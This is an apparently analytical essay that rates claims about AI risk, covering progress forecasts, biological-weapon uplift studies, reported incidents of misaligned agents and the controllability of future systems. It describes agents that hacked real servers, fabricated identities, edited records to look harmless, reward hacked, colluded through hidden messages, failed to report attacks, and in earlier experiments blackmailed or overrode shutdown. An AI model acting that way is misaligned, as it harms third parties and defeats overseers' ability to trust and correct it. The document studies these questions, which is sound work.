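Nobody has a tested theory of how AI progress depends on money, computing power and ideas, so forecasters mostly extend the trends and argue about what might slow them. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, expects the growth to continue or accelerate. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly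 because he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought this would require from three years to one.

The group acknowledges that much depends on such choices. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that extrapolating time horizons has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear which horizon, if any, would mean that programming could be fully automated, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend should bend upwards.

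Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates again after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also takes the prospect seriously but puts the chance for 2027 at under 50%. Quick revisions are reasonable when new evidence comes in, but forecasts that one partly redacted report can move this far do not yet have a firm basis.

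Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already looked much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours within weeks of her forecast.

Naam thinks that the forecasters are extrapolating from the wrong trend. From OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their own research work, he calculates that AI has an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The Epoch index implies time horizons 33 and 41 times as long. At one doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap would by itself delay the forecast progress by only about five doublings, or 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far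 more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's figures give some support to both sides. In October, its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, whereas in March they had completed 23% of tasks half as long. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the task length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. But the agents were unreliable even on short tasks. In October they completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, but on Naam's figures they reached 80% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Success at real work declines gradually as tasks get longer, so reliable automation may lag well behind the headline time horizon.

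Agents' success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that required writing code to run finished models. METR tried to cover more kinds of work in its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), exponential growth continued for some capabilities, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

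The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how, earlier in the year, METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. Two older models made no real progress, and two of the newest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cut the training time by about 1% and 1.5% respectively. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1%, so the models were at best competitive on small budgets. The contest was a hard test because people had already made dozens of improvements, including the easy ones.

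If AI research depends heavily on judgement and original ideas, progress on checkable tasks could continue for years without producing a superhuman researcher. But if companies find ways to train models for judgement, or if faster programming is enough to speed up research, the AI Futures Project could be right. We can't tell from current measurements which of these will happen. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or plateau by 2030, perhaps for lack of data or energy, that it will continue at its current rate, or that it will accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Many experts can agree with this statement because it rules out few outcomes.

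The table lists medium evidence for the forecast because of the long record of growth and the companies' huge investments. A stricter panel might count past growth as only limited evidence about 2030. With agreement this low, it would then give no confidence rating.

The deadline also affects the rating. The two camps that Rosenberg and colleagues studied almost agreed about what AI will be able to do by 2100, so a panel that used that date instead of 2030 would probably agree much more, though it would have no better measurements. The later date is still compatible with catastrophe, but it could give people decades more to learn how to control such systems.

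## Rating the claim that AI gives dangerous knowledge to people who lack it

The claim that AI gives dangerous knowledge to people who lack it is about uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from an AI system compared with other available sources, such as a search engine. A model that can answer a virologist's questions may still give little uplift to someone who wants to make a weapon, because that person might be able to find the same answers online, might misunderstand them, or might have no laboratory in which to use them. The claim belongs to the misuse route because it requires a person who intends harm, whether or not the model is misaligned.

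People make this claim in at least four versions, from weak to strong, and each needs different evidence:

1. Models can answer expert questions in biology and chemistry. A panel needs test scores for models and for human experts.
2. Novices do better on written tasks with a model than with the internet alone. This takes an experiment that compares two groups of people.
3. Novices do better in a laboratory with a model than with the internet alone. The experiment is similar, but people have to do physical work.
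4. With a model, a malicious actor could cause mass harm that they could not cause otherwise. Nobody can ethically run this experiment, so a panel has to reason from tests of the parts and from what stops such people now.

### Knowledge on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models score between 55% and 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The experts could not consult colleagues, as they normally would, but the gap is large. Bengio and colleagues report that models match or exceed experts on many tests of this kind, though evaluators have paid less attention to chemistry than to biology.

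In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to finish, to test whether they could use this knowledge. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with models from mid-2025. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. Many participants would have done better to copy the model's answer. On one test of molecular biology, novices with models averaged 25%, while a model working alone scored 49%.

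The gain disappeared on one set of tasks, where the researchers had given everyone the most important scientific paper. People without models scored 58%, and people with them scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may have come from finding the right source. Refusals by some models and an error in the instructions also affected this result. Only ten people did most of the written tests, though each answered many questions.

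Results are less consistent for writing an attack plan, which is harder than answering questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Participants, most of whom had a little relevant education, planned with either a model or a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which had been used. The researchers defined "material uplift" beforehand as a gain over public tools that was both statistically significant and of meaningful size. The experts sometimes rated the instructions as highly as an expert's, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

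The question a study can answer also depends on what it compares the model with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with either the company's new model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. The Beam group scored lower. This result helps show whether Beam adds to the danger from models people can already use, but it can't show whether either model is more helpful than the internet.

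### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of novices doing physical laboratory work. The randomised trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without the usual safety classifiers.

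The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together simulate the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Both groups had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using chatbots, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used an AI model.

The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

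Other results from the trial lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. A larger share of the model group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Because so few people had finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. This estimate uses more of the data than the main comparison, but it deserves some caution because the researchers chose the method after the fact.

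This trial had too few successes to prove that chatbots don't help, which would require a narrow interval around 1. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also doesn't support a claim of large uplift, since the interval extends well below 1. It does count against the most dramatic claims, because a fivefold improvement for these people with these models would be hard to reconcile with the result.

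The models were also out of date by the time the results came out. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same month Hong and colleagues published, had a time horizon on software tasks several times as long as that of GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial. But software tasks are a poor guide to laboratory work, so how quickly the finding goes out of date depends more on why the models helped so little.

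If novices mainly lacked manual skill, improving the written advice might not help them much. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. But the models also made mistakes, particularly when analysing genetic sequences. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, reviewed the participants' chats and found that the advice was often wrong, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and users may get better at catching them.

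Nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory trial with 2026 models. Reflection reports that its own are at an early stage.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards when a model may have reached one. OpenAI classes a model as "High" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as High in 2025 as a precaution, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached the threshold. Google DeepMind added safeguards after an early-warning alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

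In these announcements, "we cannot rule it out" reports the outcome of a decision rule, though it can sound like a finding that the models help people make weapons. The outcome depends on where the company puts the burden of proof. Suppose a company worries about anything that doubles a novice's chance of success. A trial shows a doubling if the whole interval for the ratio lies above 2, and rules one out if the whole interval lies below 2. The interval from Hong and colleagues, 0.24 to 2.62, includes 2, so the trial does neither. Given this result, a company that adds safeguards unless it can rule out a doubling would add them, and a company that waits until someone has shown a doubling would not.

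It makes sense to prefer the cautious rule, because unnecessary filters do far less harm than an epidemic. But a panel would be wrong to count the announcements as expert agreement that uplift is real, because poor testing makes it easier for a company to say it "cannot rule out" uplift, and a company that did no testing could always say so.

The announcements are still weak evidence for the claim. A company could easily have ruled out serious uplift from a model that got nearly every virology question wrong, but companies can no longer make that argument. Anthropic also ran an exercise on acquiring a biological weapon, in which people with an unprotected model did substantially better than people with the internet. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

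### From a laboratory task to mass harm

Even a novice who completed every task in the trial would still be far from having a usable weapon. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attacker must complete a series of steps, most of them physical, and that help with a few of them doesn't change the overall odds much. If there were seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven would be about 0.8%.

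The same arithmetic can also make uplift look more worrying. If a model raised the chance of success at every step from 50% to 70%, about the improvement in Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate, the chance of completing all seven would rise tenfold, to about 8%. If it helped with only two steps, the chance would be about 1.5%. These figures are not forecasts, because the 50% is only an illustration and someone who is good at one step is probably good at the next. The trial also gave little sign that gains multiply this way. In the pooled analysis, the chance of completing the three core tasks improved by an estimated factor of 1.32, about the same as for a single typical task.

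The people most able to use a model's help may be experts in neighbouring subjects rather than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that such experts could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. They may already have practical skills and access to equipment, which the trial's participants lacked or received from the organisers. A trial of novices could therefore miss the people for whom uplift matters most, though it is still debated whether AI mainly helps these experts or beginners.

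History doesn't settle the question either. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that no one has carried out an AI-enabled biological attack so far. But successful biological attacks were already extremely rare, so a few more years without one would be likely whether or not AI had made them easier.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists misuse of biology and chemistry among the subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It states that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood". The claim about expertise seems too strong for deployment, which neither Hong's trial nor Zhang's written tests covered. The panel's view that the risk is poorly understood fits the evidence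 well. Its mandate excludes military uses, so its judgement does not cover state weapons programmes.

As before, the ratings below are only illustrations:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best models answer difficult virology questions at least as well as experts do | Robust | High | Very high |
| Novices answer biology questions more accurately with a model than with the internet alone | Medium | High | High |
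| Novices complete more of the laboratory work involved in making a virus with a model than with the internet alone | Limited | Medium | Low |
| With a model, a malicious actor could cause mass harm that they could not cause otherwise | Limited | Low | No rating |

Confidence drops most sharply between the second claim and the third, which involves hands-on laboratory work. The second claim's rating can be high despite Zhang's small sample because models alone also outscore unaided novices, so a novice could improve just by copying a model's answers. Copying answers isn't enough to do laboratory work. The last claim has too little evidence and agreement to be rated.

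A larger trial with current models could change the third rating within a year. It would affect the fourth much less, because it would still leave out most of what an attacker has to do. "Mass harm" is also a lower threshold than catastrophe. Gupta and colleagues set the minimum for their scenarios at 100 casualties, far below a tenth of humanity.

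## Rating the claim that current models are misaligned

The loss-of-control route begins with misaligned models and needs no malicious person. The claim that such models exist today is the easiest kind to rate because one case can prove it, just as one black swan proves that black swans exist, no matter how many white ones there are. A panel needs good records of what the developers asked for and what the model did, and must be able to rule out that the model was simply confused or incompetent.

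However, a panel can't infer from one case how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The cause may also be unclear, because bad training and a badly designed test can produce similar behaviour. One case also doesn't show that the model has stable goals, meaning aims that it would keep pursuing across different tasks, instructions and settings.

### Invented scenarios

Until 2026, much of the evidence came from experiments that put models in invented situations. A model managing a share portfolio received an insider tip and sometimes lied to its manager about using it. Another model blackmailed an employee after finding emails about his affair. Other models overwrote a shutdown command.

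*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were prompting his signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, nearly all of them repeated requests for an orange. Nim might have learned only that making lots of signs got him food.

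Summerfield and colleagues think research on AI "scheming" (the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) repeats these mistakes. They object that it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models with words like "pretending" that assume too much. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did, which may only show that they follow instructions. In the blackmail experiment, the researchers had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal. A model in such a scenario may be playing a role, in which case we can't infer from its behavior how it would act elsewhere.

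These objections mostly concern how readily models misbehave when nobody has set them up to. But they also weaken the existence claim, because if researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs and it does, it isn't obvious whose intentions it has violated. Some experiments withstand these objections better. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 often cheated at chess, trying to rewrite the board position in 74% of games. They also quote the insider-trading paper, which calls its result an "existence proof" and declines to draw conclusions about how likely the behaviour is in practice.

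### Real targets

In July 2026, models acted against real people and companies during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI had asked agents to break into a simulated network, deliberately given them internet access, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

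In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to vouch for the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but the rate differed a lot between models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, in 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, in 35 runs, and the remaining five models had none in 44 runs combined. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

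Anthropic's own tests give a very different rate. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, or about one per 47,000 runs. Anthropic had intended to seal its tests off from the internet, whereas AISI had opened the connection on purpose, so the two rates describe different situations, and neither is an estimate for ordinary use.

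The largest incident took place at OpenAI while the company was running ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can break into a program through one specified weakness. Agents that should have been working alone found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them used this message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attacking agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

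Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30.

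OpenAI itself says the agents were looking for solutions. The difference matters little for the existence claim, because in both accounts the agents were trying to pass the test without doing the task. METR's figures are also rough, since AI models sorted the motives and the researchers didn't have time to check the results in detail.

This is a much better case for the existence claim than the invented scenarios. The instructions limited the agents to the specified weakness, and the agents clearly didn't lack skill. In the sample of transcripts that METR checked for whether agents saw their work as cheating, agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and METR saw none that decided the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This counts against the early suggestion in Fortune (2026) that the agents may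 not have regarded their work as cheating.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what produces its behaviour. In a study that Summerfield and colleagues describe, models that had relied on a hint mentioned it in only 20–30% of cases. However, the agents' actions support the same conclusion as their written reasoning. They spent days looking for ways to make a forbidden solution appear legitimate, which would have been pointless if the solution had been allowed.

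### Four explanations

**Faulty tests.** Both July incidents involved tasks that were impossible or looked impossible. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the task. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

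Faulty tests clearly contributed, but they better explain why the agents got stuck than why they attacked someone instead of giving up. In some of AISI's runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside the task. AISI admits, though, that it had not specifically told agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*, OpenAI says that the prompt did forbid the two actions its model took.

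OpenAI considers **reward hacking**, which means scoring well without doing the intended task, a main cause of the incident. During training, the company asked one agent to recreate some software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In the run for which it published figures, attempts to probe off-limits systems also became more common.

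This is good evidence for a plausible mechanism, but it comes from a company investigating itself. Two things can also increase together without one causing the other. A stronger test would train a second model in the same way, but without rewarding the cheating, and see whether it still attacked anyone. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

Some of the behaviour is also hard to explain as an attempt to score well. The agents worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, but OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed. To get information for the others, some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training in which agents worked together through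 an official tool.

A model might misbehave because it thinks the situation is fictional role-play. AISI has mixed evidence on whether its agent believed this. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that studies AI's dangers, thinks Mythos 5 apparently knew it was targeting a real person.

The three models in Anthropic's incidents reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. Mythos 5 realised that it was on the live internet and would be attacking a real target, but then persuaded itself that everything was simulated. A newer research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, though Anthropic thinks it had already gone too far. Role-play is therefore a reasonable explanation for Mythos 5 but a poor one for Opus 4.7. If Mythos 5 also took the people it deceived in AISI's test for part of the exercise,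 its behaviour there was partly a factual mistake, which makes AISI's case weaker evidence of misalignment than the attack on Hugging Face.

The incidents could have come from models with stable goals of their own or from models that have learned to cheat when a task is hard. They favour the first explanation only if they are more likely under it than under the second, and either kind of model might have attacked Hugging Face.

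OpenAI's follow-up experiments are more informative. When the company ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for its products, models' tendency to break into other systems could fall to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. Such a large drop makes the tendency look more like a habit triggered by the situation than a stable goal. The result is preliminary, though, and a model that pursued its own goals only when it expected no oversight could show the same pattern.

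The transcripts contain little sign of a hidden agenda. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since their tampering was aimed at the automatic scorer. But the agents didn't report the attack to anyone. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting people to what other agents were doing, and none tried.

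AISI likewise thinks its agents acted as they did to complete the task. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The name fits because a genie in a folk tale grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

### How far the incidents answer the critics

Some of Summerfield and colleagues' objections don't apply to these incidents. Nobody wrote a story to tempt OpenAI's agents into attacking Hugging Face, and the servers were real. AISI published the total number of runs, so readers can see how many went as intended. Critics have accused AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of their products, but The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities* (2026) points out that this charge is harder to make against a government institute. Summerfield and his co-authors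 also wrote their critique at AISI, so the institute knew the case for scepticism.

The lack of control conditions is still a problem. OpenAI's comparison of different instructions is a start, but outsiders would need to repeat it. Researchers also still don't agree on a theory of what would distinguish a goal from a learned habit. METR describes agents as showing "altruism" towards their peers, which is the kind of language Summerfield and colleagues warn about.

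METR's method even risks an error similar to the one the ape researchers made. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. METR's researchers found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They worry that its summaries were too charitable or made the agents' work seem more impressive than it was.

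### Why one high rating doesn't carry over

Here is how a panel might rate the four versions of the claim. The ratings are illustrations, based only on the experiments and incidents above:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one current model has acted against its developers' intentions for reasons other than lack of ability | Robust | High | Very high |
| Training that rewarded cheating contributed to the attack on Hugging Face | Medium | Medium | Medium |
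| Current models often do serious things of this kind in ordinary use | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Current models have stable goals that conflict with those of their developers | Limited | Low | No rating |

Agreement on the first claim is high partly because OpenAI describes its agents' actions as misaligned, even though it had an obvious interest in denying the claim.

The low rating for frequency doesn't mean that serious misbehaviour is rare. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, but its incident isn't enough to establish how common such activity is elsewhere. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. To turn such a count into a rate, a panel would need to know how many times people had used the agents. Even a very low rate could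 matter, because if people gave agents 100 million tasks a day, one serious failure per million tasks would mean 100 a day.

The rating also depends on what "serious" means. OpenAI considers reward hacking a problem in all current leading models, so a claim that models sometimes take forbidden shortcuts would deserve a much higher rating than one about attacks on other companies.

If a panel printed only "current models are misaligned (very high confidence)", many readers would take it to mean more than the evidence supports. The sentence doesn't specify how many models are misaligned or how often. In the same way, "mosquitoes carry malaria" is true although most mosquitoes don't. Someone who uses a chatbot at work might conclude that it is probably working against them, and someone already worried about catastrophe might conclude that scientists have found AI systems with hostile goals.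 These readers would be applying the very high rating to the third and fourth rows of the table, although it belongs to the first.

A model doesn't need hostile goals to be dangerous, since one that attacks other companies whenever a task is hard could do great damage while carrying out an ordinary assignment. But the reason for the behaviour affects what developers should do. If models misbehave because training rewarded cheating, developers can try to remove those rewards and give models tasks they can solve. If models have stable goals, better tasks won't be enough, and good behaviour in tests will be less reassuring. Evidence that one current model misbehaved can't settle whether either remedy would work on much more capable systems, which is a question about control.

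## Rating the claim that future systems can or cannot be controlled

The fourth component claim, that future systems may not be controllable, is easy to defend only because of the word "may". Without it, a panel would have to rate either the claim that people will be able to control future AI systems or the claim that they won't. More experiments on today's models would only partly help the panel do so.

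This claim is hard to rate partly because nobody has built the systems in question. Engineers can use tested theory to predict how an unbuilt bridge will behave, but they have no such theory for these systems. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, explains that developers can't fully predict how even the models they are training now will behave.

The claim also covers many designs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes AI systems by how autonomous they are, how general, and how intelligent within their own field. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one field but has no autonomy. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. Both are easy to control, and a system that combined all three properties would be the hardest to control.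 "Future systems" therefore includes some that people will almost certainly be able to control. The argument for catastrophe is about systems much stronger than today's that would act on their own and surpass skilled people in most fields.

Whether such systems can be controlled also depends on what people do in the meantime. According to Bengio and colleagues, people lose control only if a system has the ability to undermine it, a tendency to do so, and the opportunity. The opportunity depends on the importance of the systems it works with, its access to resources such as the internet or cloud computing, and its permissions. People decide all of these, at least at first. Rating the claim therefore partly means forecasting laws, budgets and business decisions, as forecasting catastrophe does.

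### What counts as losing control

Researchers don't agree on what "loss of control" means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the AI literature for their *Loss of Control Playbook* and found no common definition. Definitions from older industries didn't help either. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or the loss of a radioactive source.

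Two of the definitions they quote differ greatly. In a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, any one of several scenarios counts as loss of control, and the first is that a system behaves contrary to the instructions of its designers or operators. By that definition, OpenAI lost control when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Gladstone Action Plan, from 2024, reserves the term for a system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact", which has never happened. Depending on the definition, "people will lose control of an AI system" is therefore either already true or a forecast of something unprecedented.

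The expert panels are closer to each other but still differ. Bengio and colleagues include cases in which people could regain control only at extreme cost, but exclude "passive" loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer really make the decisions. The Singapore Consensus includes passive loss but requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Someone who expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, but doesn't expect the systems to resist them, might accept the claim under the Singapore definition and reject it under the other.

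Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single definition. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on scales of severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a deviation. A panel could rate each degree separately, though the boundaries are rough and Stix and colleagues give no probabilities.

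Researchers also have trouble measuring the risk. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call its assessment "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Researchers can test for warning signs, such as whether a model copies itself to another computer or resists shutdown, but each test covers one ability under particular conditions. To escape control, a system would need several such abilities at once, over a long period, while people tried to stop it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not do this, partly because agents could not work on their own for long enough. That reason has weakened, because OpenAI's agents pursued a forbidden solution for days in July.

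### Three statements about control

People who say that nobody can control advanced AI may mean any of these:

1. Nobody today has a reliable method for keeping much stronger systems under control.
2. Present methods will fail on much stronger systems.
3. Nobody will find a method that works in time.

The lack of a reliable method for controlling future systems doesn't mean that present methods will fail, because an unproven method might turn out to work. And if present methods do fail, someone may still find a better one. In 1940, doctors had no drug that reliably cured tuberculosis, but by the early 1950s they had a combination of drugs that did.

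### Whether anyone has a reliable method today

The United Nations panel said in July 2026 that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are "lacking". Elsewhere in the report, it makes the weaker claim that they are "underdeveloped". It also says that keeping agents controllable as their abilities grow is an unsolved problem. Bengio and colleagues likewise call AI alignment an open scientific problem.

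The limits of testing support this view. Someone has to test a method to know that it is reliable, but the worst behaviour a test finds shows only that the model can be at least that bad. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues give the example of April 2025, when OpenAI's tests failed to reveal that a version of GPT-4o agreed with users so readily that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Models have also begun to recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research found this so often in a Claude 4.6 model that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. If researchers can't establish how today's models behave at their worst, they can hardly know that a method will control much stronger ones.

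The United Nations panel adds that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions. This is true, but it is weaker evidence that future systems can't be controlled, because nobody can guarantee that an aircraft won't crash either. People trust aircraft because of their long record of safe flights, and much stronger AI systems have no such record. Recent failures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because existing methods could have prevented many of them, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues. Some happened because companies didn't use the methods they had.

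The panels agree with one another, but they aren't independent. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the United Nations panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. The other two documents also draw on the International AI Safety Report, so the three shouldn't count as separate findings. It is more persuasive that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the Singapore Consensus, because these companies would have strong reason to announce a reliable method of control if they had one.

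The United Nations panel says firmly that reliable methods are lacking and that the risk grows as people give systems more freedom to act, but it doesn't give a probability that people will lose control. It lists examples of topics on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Loss of control isn't among them, but this omission doesn't show that the panel is confident people will lose control.

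### Whether present methods will fail on much stronger systems

Developers often train models on human judgements of their answers, a method that works only as well as people can judge those answers. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, such feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The problem could be much worse with systems that know more than the people judging them. Bengio and colleagues also cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviour that training rewards by mistake.

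Another method is to read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, as METR's investigators did after the attack on Hugging Face. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. This is some evidence that present methods will fail, but monitoring may still be possible, and a single comparison doesn't establish a trend. It also doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. If something OpenAI did in training caused the change, the company may be able to undo it, but if more capable models simply need to write down less of their reasoning, the problem will probably grow.

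Other evidence suggests that methods can improve along with the models. People can still get around safeguards against misuse, but Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that developers have made this much harder. Those safeguards work against human attackers, though, so the result is weaker evidence about a system that is itself trying to avoid control.

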